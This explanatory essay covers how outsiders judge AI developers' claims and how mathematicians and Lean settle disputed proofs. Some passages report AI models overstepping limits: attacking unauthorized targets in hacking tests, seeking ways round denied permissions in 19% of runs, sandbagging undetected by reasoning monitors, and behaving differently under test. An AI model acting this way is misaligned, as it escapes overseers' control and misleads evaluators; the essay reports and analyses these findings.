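# How expert communities judge disputed claims from AI developers

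## What is being judged, and what counts as settling it

AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, regularly announce that a model has proved a theorem, passed a hard test or become safe enough to release. Mathematicians, testing organisations, customers and governments then have to decide whether to believe them, usually knowing less about the model than the company does. How they can settle a claim depends largely on what kind of claim it is. A single announcement tends to combine several kinds, and evidence that settles one can leave another unresolved.

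### One announcement taken apart

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains two new theorems about prime numbers. One is that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. OpenAI says Astra "helped establish" the new bound. It also reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and calls Astra its "most aligned model". An aligned model is roughly one that does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. In support, the company describes a test of whether a model stuck on a very hard hacking task will attack something it has no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

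The bound of 186 is a *checkable result*, a statement that is true or false regardless of who found it and that others can confirm from the published argument. The score is part of a *capability claim*, a statement that a model can do something at a stated rate and under stated conditions. "Astra helped" is an *attribution claim*, a statement about which system reached a result, with how much human help, and from what prior work. The hacking test supports a *safety claim*, a statement that a model or its deployment will not cause a stated harm, or will cause it only below a stated rate.

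AI developers' announcements commonly mix claims that need different kinds of evidence. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians had checked the proof. OpenAI added that the model had solved the problem "autonomously" and was a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics. The outside check strongly supports the claim that the conjecture is false but provides almost no evidence about how the model produced the proof.

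### Results that anyone can check

A proof is an argument from accepted starting points to a conclusion, in which each step follows from what came before. In practice, mathematicians accept a proof when other experts have read it and found no step that fails to follow as stated. Acceptance is therefore partly a social matter, as Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* points out, and experts do make mistakes. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, newspapers celebrated it before a reviewer found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair. Still, the reviewer could find the flaw from the written argument, without trusting Wiles or knowing how he had spent the previous seven years.

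Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly, but that "AI has broken that signal". This is one reason for the interest in proof assistants, programs that check every logical step of a proof written in their own formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes so many steps that a computer generally has to do it. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the main reason to choose it is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already verified in Lean.

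A proof that Lean accepts is a *certificate*, meaning evidence that anyone can check without trusting the person who produced it. The factors of an enormous number are a simpler certificate, since anyone can multiply them back together. A recent example is the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which Lean's users vouched for a 17-million-line proof of that conjecture about primes one day after its release. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one announced, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that code written by an AI needs some tests before anyone relies on it. Outsiders can run those tests too, because the developer of a checkable result can give them everything they need.

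### Claims about the model behind the result

One proof shows that a model succeeded once, but a capability claim is about what the model can be expected to do. Judging such a claim requires knowing how many attempts the model made, on which problems, and with what resources.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that different models face the same test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, argues that AI solutions to open problems "fall short of a systematic study" of what the models can do. It introduces a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. The models worked alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and had to deliver each answer as a Lean proof. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. The same model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but the two figures don't conflict, because the Tier 4 problems already had known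 answers. "Astra can do research mathematics" is therefore too vague to settle until someone specifies which problems, how often it solves them, and at what cost.

Even then, a certificate covers only part of a claim. Lean can confirm the proofs that Astra found, but readers have to rely on Adamczewski and Bloom for the failures, the spending limit and the absence of hints. For a developer's own scores, they have to rely on the developer, which holds the model and sets the test conditions. OpenAI's footnotes describe several such conditions. Each score is the model's best at any effort setting. The tests ran in OpenAI's research environment or through its API, so the output may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get. OpenAI also changed two settings when it ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, and says the changes better match real-world use.

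Outsiders can test the version a company sells, and sometimes they learn a lot from it. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026) is dated September 4, one day after the launch, and has the byline "GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), prompted by Romyar Sharifi". A manuscript like that is decent evidence that the released model can do this kind of work when a mathematician prompts it, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Failures are harder to interpret because results depend on *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools and computing time that testers use to get a model's best performance. An outsider who gets a poor result may have a weak model or may have used it badly.

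It can be unclear who produced a result even when the result itself is beyond doubt. OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes* presents the other launch-day theorem. Its abstract states that, for large enough X, the largest gap between consecutive primes up to X is at least a constant times log X (log₂ X)² log₄ X / (log₃ X)², where log₂ means the logarithm of the logarithm, and so on. The abstract ends with the sentence "The proof is due to GPT 6 Astra." A number theorist can check the bound, but checking it doesn't show who produced the proof. To settle that, an outsider would want the prompts, the failed attempts, any suggestions from staff, and some idea of what the model had seen in training. OpenAI holds nearly all of this. It published an abridged record of the model's reasoning for both theorems, which helps, but it also chose what to leave out of that record.

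Part of an attribution claim may become certifiable. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a method by which a company commits to a particular model in advance and then attaches to each response a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. The prototype has a high overhead, which Pogorelec (2026) puts at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Even with no overhead, such a proof would show only which model produced the response, not whether the best idea in the argument came from the person who typed the prompt.

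### Claims that something will not happen

Safety claims are the hardest of the four to settle, and the 0% figure for Astra illustrates why. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test behind it. OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model succeeds by capturing a hidden "flag", and planted a second flag in a part of the testing system that the model was not authorized to attack. Reaching the planted flag took real effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. Astra never tried to capture it. OpenAI cautions that the result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary", since the test covered only two planted services in unusual circumstances. In a different test, where Astra ran into warnings or denied permissions during office work, it looked for a way round them in 19% of runs.

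A clean test record cannot rule out rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. So after 300 clean trials, a tester working at the usual 95% confidence still cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean roughly 10,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million tasks a day. More trials lower the rate that cannot be ruled out, but never to zero. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is often its weakest assumption.

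Mathematicians can settle claims about infinitely many cases because a proof reasons from definitions and so covers every case at once. Nobody can derive the behaviour of a large neural network this way, so developers have to argue for safety from evidence that is always incomplete. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) largely takes this form. Its section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims nobody intended, rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic splits two of the eight into sub-claims and lists ways the whole argument might fail. An outsider can look for gaps in such an argument much as a mathematician looks for gaps in a proof. But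 a premise such as the claim that strong covert capabilities are unlikely rests on tests and records inside the company, so an outsider cannot confirm it from the document alone.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Third-party assessors* are people or bodies outside the developer that examine its models, practices or claims. One example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. People use several words loosely for what assessors do, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Frontier AI Auditing*. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true. *Evaluation* means measuring or characterising a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, whether or not anyone has made a claim. An *audit* is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. It gives others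 assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For the most advanced AI, Brundage and colleagues reserve the word for examinations by outsiders with deep access to non-public information.

Running Astra on 68 Erdős problems is evaluation, and confirming that the 97.6% score came from the model and settings OpenAI described would be verification. Finding out whether OpenAI monitors its internal models as thoroughly as it states would take something like an audit. By that standard, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is an assessment but hardly an audit, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word, and in January 2026 they judged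 the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Why mathematics, and where the comparison weakens

Mathematics is a useful comparison because its standard is explicit, so two people who disagree about a proof can usually agree on what would settle the matter. It also has a long record of awkward cases. In 1976, for example, mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Many colleagues were upset, and Live Science recounts that confidence grew only gradually, helped by a simpler proof in 1997 and a formal one in 2005. Mathematicians now also have practice with large numbers of AI results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, a sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

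The comparison weakens when evidence is secret. A mathematician who kept the key step of a proof private would get no credit for the theorem, while an AI developer can withhold evidence and release the model anyway. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

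Evidence about models is also probabilistic. A failure rate has a margin of error, depends on which tasks the testers chose, and may be out of date once the developer updates the model, whereas a correct proof stays correct. Two competent assessors can look at the same figures and reasonably disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

Finally, a model, unlike a theorem, may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected by the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI was pushing the model to evade those monitors at the time, so the finding shows what Astra can do. How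 often it would do so unprompted is harder to determine.

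## How mathematicians settle a disputed proof by reading it

Reading a proof is slow, and readers can miss mistakes. Experts first decide whether a claim deserves their time. The author may then explain it to a few of them, and a journal sends it to a referee. Readers report any *gap*, a step that does not follow as written, whether or not it can be repaired. The author then fixes the argument or withdraws it. If the proof survives, other mathematicians simplify it and build on it, and they often find remaining mistakes as they do.

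### Deciding what deserves a reading

Experts receive more wrong proofs of famous statements than they can read. Many concern P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most specialists expect the answer to be no, written P ≠ NP. In *Debunking Proofs* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, a researcher recalls reading such papers as a graduate student until finding a mistake or, more often, reaching a point where the text was incomprehensible. By 2009 the researcher had stopped opening them, and wanted anyone with a new attempt to explain first how it gets around the known barriers, which are theorems showing that whole families of methods cannot settle the problem.

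The post also describes a quick test: try the argument on an easy problem. One author thought he might have shown that computers cannot quickly find a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point once. But his whole argument applied equally well to Eulerian cycles, which use every connection once and which computers can find quickly. This showed that the proof was wrong without anyone having to find the faulty line.

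An author's record also counts. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for publishers, plus about 100 technical referee reports. Editors said that new PhDs get a stricter reading than established authors, and that referees trust an established author mainly within the author's speciality. Top journals also ask senior mathematicians whether a result matters before anyone checks whether it is true (Greiffenhagen, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*).

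Experts' knowledge of a problem can be a better guide to whether a proof is right than the author's reputation. In August 2017 Norbert Blum, who had held a record in the theory of circuits for over 30 years, posted a 38-page claimed proof that P ≠ NP. It was clear and discussed the known barriers to such a proof. But on Tuesday the 15th, without working through the details, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson told his readers to come back and call him a closed-minded fool if nobody had refuted it by the end of the week. By Friday the experts agreed that it had failed. Aaronson (2017) explains in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP* that Blum was extending a method from the 1980s that experts believed worked only because it dealt with an unusually weak kind of circuit.

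Triage can also reject a correct proof, as it nearly did in 1984. Louis de Branges, at Purdue University, had proved the Bieberbach conjecture, which dates from 1916. It states that if a function f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … never takes the same value twice inside the unit disc, the size of aₙ is never more than n. Few American experts wanted to read the proof, because de Branges had earlier published a false proof about another well-known problem and the new argument was part of a book manuscript of more than 350 pages.

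### Going through it with the author

De Branges took the manuscript to Leningrad that spring. A seminar there included several specialists in this kind of function, among them Isaak Milin, whose stronger conjecture de Branges was actually proving. They went through the argument with him over a series of meetings, confirmed it, and helped him cut material the proof did not need. The version he published in 1985 is 16 pages long. A seminar that works turns a text few people can follow into one that many can, because listeners can stop the author at every unclear step.

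Checking a proof works less well when the audience lets the speaker set the pace. Before Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he presented it in a lecture course that his colleague Nick Katz attended. Katz missed the flaw there and found it only later, as a referee. When Vladimir Voevodsky, a future Fields medallist, lectured in Princeton in 1999 and 2000, Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky (2014) recalls in *Univalent Foundations* that he discovered only then that his proof of a key lemma (an intermediate result) in a paper from 1992–93 contained a mistake, and that the lemma could not be saved as stated.

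### Refereeing

A journal referee normally works alone from a finished text. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent 50 hours on one and another had done nothing else for about six weeks. Most editors ask for a single report because a second would duplicate so much work. Referees rarely check a proof line by line. One interviewee explained that when a 70-page paper tackles a well-known problem, an expert may start at page 37, knowing that the hard step has to be there.

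That is a sensible use of scarce time, but it means referees barely read the parts that seem plausible. One referee of a 34-page paper read the first part closely, thought it excellent, and "simply believed the second part". Even a willing panel can fail to verify a very long proof, as happened with the Kepler conjecture. Referees often tell the editor only that they followed the argument and found no mistakes, and the American Mathematical Society asks only that a referee be "reasonably convinced" of a paper's accuracy.

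Greiffenhagen relied on what editors said and on documents they chose to share, mostly from the stronger journals, so the study shows how referees work but not how often they miss errors. Nobody seems to have a good figure for that. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, cite a 1972 estimate that half of published proofs contain errors. Greiffenhagen quotes the original passage, in which the writer reports hearing this from a former editor, who said it "somewhat in jest".

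### Finding the gap

Referees get stuck at a gap in a proof more often than they catch an outright falsehood, which they seldom do. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees called a gap "a spot where a miracle happens". The referees can't tell whether the author left out a routine argument or one that doesn't exist.

Two referees spent the whole summer of 1993 working to understand Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. They got stuck many times and emailed Wiles daily. He could easily answer most of their questions, but he couldn't answer one about an upper bound on the size of an object called a Selmer group. Wiles had adapted a recent method of Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach to get the bound, but his adaptation did not establish the bound that the rest of the proof needed.

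In 2010 a crowd of readers publicly checked a claimed proof of P ≠ NP by Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP. He had circulated it privately, but it leaked on August 7. Lipton and Regan (2013), in *People, Problems, and Proofs*, recount the discussion that followed on their blog and on a wiki that other mathematicians helped set up. After about 40 minutes, Regan doubted one step. It needed a logical language that could describe every problem in P, the class of quickly solvable problems, and he suspected that Deolalikar's version could describe only some of them. If so, Deolalikar had shown, at best, that a hard problem lies outside some smaller class, which would leave P versus NP unresolved.

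On August 12 the blog published a letter from Neil Immerman, an expert on such languages, who identified two restrictions in the paper that had this effect. Other readers criticized the part about the solutions of random logic problems, and Terence Tao then found a third, more fundamental flaw. In less than two weeks, readers had found what still seem to be all the major problems.

Russell Impagliazzo, a prominent complexity theorist, said he was "distressed to see so many people spending a lot of time on this". Tao replied that the joint effort had probably reduced the total time spent, since dozens of experts would otherwise have repeated the same groundwork alone. Nobody measured the hours, but Tao is probably right about claims that are already widely known. His argument is a weaker reason to publicise a claim that few experts have heard of.

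Readers knew that Blum's paper contained an error before they knew where it was. Researchers in the 1980s had proved that circuits built only from AND and OR gates must be enormous to carry out certain tasks. Blum's Theorem 6 would have extended such bounds to circuits that also use NOT gates. But Éva Tardos had long before constructed a function that circuits with NOT gates can compute at modest size, even though the 1980s method shows that circuits without them must be enormous to do so. Theorem 6 would imply that no circuit of modest size can compute her function, so the theorem had to be false.

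That contradiction proves that Blum made a mistake somewhere. On August 18, a commenter called "vloodin" traced it to Step 1 in the proof of Theorem 6. The comment appeared under *On the Edge of Eclipses and P=NP* (2017), a post on Lipton and Regan's blog. Aaronson had not checked every step himself, but several experts confirmed to him that vloodin had correctly located the mistake.

### Repair or withdrawal

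On August 30 Blum posted a notice that began "The proof is wrong", and in October he added a short explanation of the mistake. Many withdrawals are less public. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a serious error while correcting the page proofs of his own paper, which the referee had passed, and wrote to the journal to withdraw it. Someone else proved the theorem two years later.

Mathematicians can't easily tell from a gap in a proof how much work it will take to fix. In November 2015 László Babai of the University of Chicago announced a much faster method for deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. For networks with n points, he claimed a running time of at most exp((log n)ᶜ) for some constant c. Harald Helfgott, who was preparing to present the proof at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris, found an error in the analysis of the running time. On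 January 4, 2017 Babai announced the error and replaced his claim with a weaker bound that still beat the old record. Five days later he announced a repair that restored the original claim, and Helfgott presented the corrected proof that month.

Richard Taylor helped Wiles with his year-long repair. In September 1994, while trying to understand why the Kolyvagin–Flach method had failed, Wiles saw how an approach he had abandoned years before could work. Spencer Bloch's groundbreaking 1986 paper also needed repair. According to Voevodsky, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in its Lemma 1.1 soon after publication, and almost all of the paper's claims depended on that lemma. The new proof, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, did not become public until 1993, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

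These cases show that a reported gap alone is a poor predictor of the final verdict. Babai did well to tell people which weaker result they could rely on in the meantime.

### Rewriting and reuse

In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in three papers, about 70 pages in all, without submitting them to a journal. Roughly, the conjecture is that any finite three-dimensional space without edges is a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Perelman lectured on the work in the United States and answered questions, but he left many details to the reader.

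Three teams wrote out Perelman's arguments in detail, each taking hundreds of pages: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, John Morgan and Gang Tian, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu. Kleiner and Lott reported some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in Perelman's papers, but found that his own methods could fix them all. Writing out a proof this way tests it much harder than refereeing does, because the writer has to supply every step, including those that look plausible. Helfgott found Babai's error the same way.

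Mathematicians also test a theorem by using it. If enough of them draw consequences from a false theorem, one of those consequences will eventually conflict with what they already know. Editors told Greiffenhagen that mistakes usually surface when someone applies a result or tries to prove it by a different route, and that the author is most often the one who finds them. Prize committees allow time for this, though waiting helps only if someone reads the paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered a million dollars for the Poincaré conjecture, asks for at least two years after publication and for general acceptance among mathematicians.

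Simplifying a proof helps because it shows which parts of the argument are essential. Carl FitzGerald and Christian Pommerenke soon published an even shorter version of de Branges's proof, which any specialist could check in an afternoon or two. Wiles's proof benefited from being extended. By 2001 four mathematicians, including Taylor, had developed his methods enough to prove the whole of a conjecture about elliptic curves, of which he had needed only a part. They could hardly have done that without understanding the methods in detail.

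### How errors survive

From 1993, several groups studied Voevodsky's 1992–93 paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed the bad lemma. He later proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006. The consequences people had drawn from the paper were true and led to no contradictions, which probably helps explain why reuse didn't expose the error.

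Voevodsky, who said the story scared him, had another explanation. He thought that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check, and resembles arguments known to be correct. Survey results reported by Weber and colleagues fit this view. Of 118 research mathematicians, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because a journal had published it, and 83% said the same about being very confident in a proof in a respected journal because they trusted its author. Mathematicians are more divided about relying on reputation when they referee. Among 54 with refereeing experience, 39% said they often felt very confident in a proof they were refereeing because they trusted its author, and 41% disagreed.

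A whole field can overlook the same errors. From the late nineteenth century, a group of Italian geometers led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi discovered a great deal about algebraic surfaces, the shapes that polynomial equations define. They relied heavily on geometric intuition, and their definitions were often too loose for an outsider to identify which step of a proof had failed. In 1946 Severi claimed to prove that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where it pinches like the tip of a double cone. Fifty years later Wolf Barth constructed one with 65. By then Oscar Zariski, André Weil and others had rebuilt the subject on algebraic foundations. Many of the Italian theorems remained true, but mathematicians had to prove them again.

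Sometimes a few insiders know about a gap in a proof while everyone else treats the theorem as settled. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries. In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the effort to classify them, declared the classification complete. But one large case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on an unfinished manuscript of around 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages.

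The full proof runs to more than 10,000 pages and almost certainly contains errors that nobody has found. Aschbacher said so in 2005, as Weber and colleagues note, but he still considers the theorem proved. His confidence must rest partly on a judgement that the remaining errors are small and that specialists could repair them, which is reasonable for a result so many people have worked with. Such judgements can be wrong, as in the quasithin case, where the repair took 1,200 pages.

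### How far readers agree

Famous disputes are not representative, so researchers have also given ordinary mathematicians the same short proof and compared their verdicts. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an undergraduate calculus argument that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure ones to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When the researchers showed people who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, most did not change their minds.

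That last result seems to contradict the idea that experts agree once somebody points to the bad step. But the participants judged alone and had no stake in the answer, and some may have thought the objection was about missing detail. They could agree on what the argument left out and still disagree about whether a proof may leave it out.

Other studies leave it unclear how common such disagreement is. Weber and colleagues combine two small experiments in which a total of 20 mathematicians judged two short arguments from elementary number theory. Two published mathematicians had picked the first as clearly valid and the second as clearly invalid, but only 14 of the 20 accepted the first and only 12 rejected the second. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical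 proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, and they regarded both as unusual. The larger sample deserves more weight, though so few arguments can't represent mathematics as a whole.

An author's reputation can affect how persuasive mathematicians find an argument. In an experiment that Weber and colleagues describe, 190 mathematicians rated an argument's persuasiveness from 0 to 100. Half of them learned that it came from a textbook by the eminent J. E. Littlewood, and they rated it over 17 points higher on average than the others did. The argument was not a full proof, and the effect vanished when the researchers used actual proofs, perhaps because these were simple enough for readers to judge unaided. The effect of reputation on hard proofs by trusted authors, the kind Voevodsky worried about, remains largely untested.

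### What ends a dispute

In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that the main theorem of a 1989 paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was false, but he couldn't say which step of their proof was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply, so the mistake might have been theirs or Simpson's. Other researchers stopped using the theorem, but nobody pursued the dispute, and Voevodsky remained sure he was right until the autumn of 2013.

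Blum's critics also began with a counterexample, and they prevailed within days. Their counterexample was a function that specialists had known and accepted for decades, whereas Simpson's was new and about as intricate as the proof it challenged. They also soon identified the faulty step. When an objection identifies a step, any competent reader can check that one inference instead of weighing two long arguments against each other, so the critic's standing hardly matters. Vloodin had also been one of the sharpest readers of Deolalikar's paper seven years earlier, and Lipton and Regan still did not know who Vloodin was when they published their book. But identifying a step does not guarantee agreement, as the long dispute over the abc conjecture shows.

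It also matters whether the author answers objections. Wiles and Babai engaged with the specific objection, and so, in the end, did Blum. Deolalikar addressed only one fairly easy question, why his argument would not also prove that a simple problem called 2-SAT is hard, and did not respond to the main criticisms. Immerman and Tao had already shown what was wrong with the proof, so his silence could not save it. When critics have only a suspicion, the dispute can stay unresolved indefinitely. One editor told Greiffenhagen about a paper that no expert would comment on. The editor learned why only at a party, where it emerged that the specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake.

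Someone besides the author must be able to defend a proof, but for some papers perhaps five people in the world can follow all the details. The quasithin case stayed open for two decades partly because so few people could finish it. When Perelman turned down the Clay prize in 2010, he had long since stopped discussing his proof in public, but anyone with a question about it could take it to one of three teams.

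## What a machine-checked proof settles

Human readers miss many errors because they skip steps that look plausible, but a proof assistant checks every step. For decades, though, writing a proof in a form software could check was too much work for almost any theorem. Two of the best-known early projects formalised proofs that readers had tried and failed to check by hand.

### Proofs too long for their readers

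In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem. It used the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that country aside, coloured the rest of the map, then freed a colour for the missing country by swapping two colours along a chain of connected countries. When there were five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap works on its own, but making both can leave two adjacent countries with the same colour. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890.

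Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 by checking cases. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 patterns, and a computer spent more than 1,000 hours confirming that none of them can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. Sceptics could doubt both the program and the hundreds of pages that people had checked by hand. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to verify the proof, soon gave up, and wrote a simpler one that still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier, at Microsoft Research, formalised that version in a proof assistant called Coq. By 2005 Coq had checked both the mathematics and the program that worked through the cases.

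Thomas Hales had similar trouble with the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges (about 74%). In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof with around 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal still published it in 2005.

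Hales had by then started Flyspeck, a project to formalise the whole argument, which finished in 2014. He estimates that it took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. In 2026 AI made this kind of work far faster. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### How the software checks a proof

A person or an AI writes definitions, a statement and a formal proof in Lean. The proof usually consists of high-level commands, such as one to simplify an expression. Lean expands these commands into a *proof term*, which spells out every inference. A small core program, the *kernel*, then checks the term against a fixed set of rules.

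Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly in the programmer's sense of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When a proof applies this function to an object p, Lean's kernel works out what p proves, confirms that it is P, and accepts the result as a proof of Q. Verifying a long proof takes vast numbers of these small checks.

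In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe a design in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proof terms, and they consider it a natural fit for AI. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy, because it should reject a bad proof term even if the software that produced the term is buggy or dishonest.

Every proof also rests on axioms. Lean has three standard ones, and a user can list the axioms a given theorem depends on. The list exposes the common trick of leaving a hole in a proof by writing "sorry". Lean accepts the hole with a warning, but lists it as an extra axiom.

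### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, writes the blog Xena. In November 2026 he set out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it.

He first asks whether the formal statement matches the announced one. He gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, but no proof of it would compile. Accidentally making a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may have an easy proof.

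A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the zero immediately, but some statements are much harder to read. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is fairly good evidence, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the theorem false.

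Sometimes nobody has formalised the main theorem. Buzzard counted 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. It released Lean code alongside each paper, and a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

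The second question is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, he put the code in an isolated sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled, though it took nearly 20 times as long as the whole of Mathlib, as he reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026). It is a little awkward for a checker to depend on the developer's hardware, but anyone with a big enough machine can repeat the run.

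The third question is whether the code proves the statement that people have read. A large codebase could contain a changed definition that makes a familiar name mean something easier to prove, and readers might not notice. Lean's *Comparator* tool can catch this. Someone writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem using trusted definitions and leaves out the proof. Comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no extra axioms.

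The last question is whether the proof is valid or exploits a flaw in the kernel. Until the summer of 2026, worrying about such an exploit might have seemed paranoid.

### A false proof that Lean accepted

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's code exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and did not refute the conjecture. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bug to a short proof of False, Lean's standard contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the bug could be used to "prove" any statement.

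In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains a bug in how its kernel handled types whose definitions nest them inside other types, such as a tree made of a node and a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler form before checking it. The translation dropped parameters that the definition never used, so the kernel never checked them and could miss an ill-formed expression that a proof contained in one of them.

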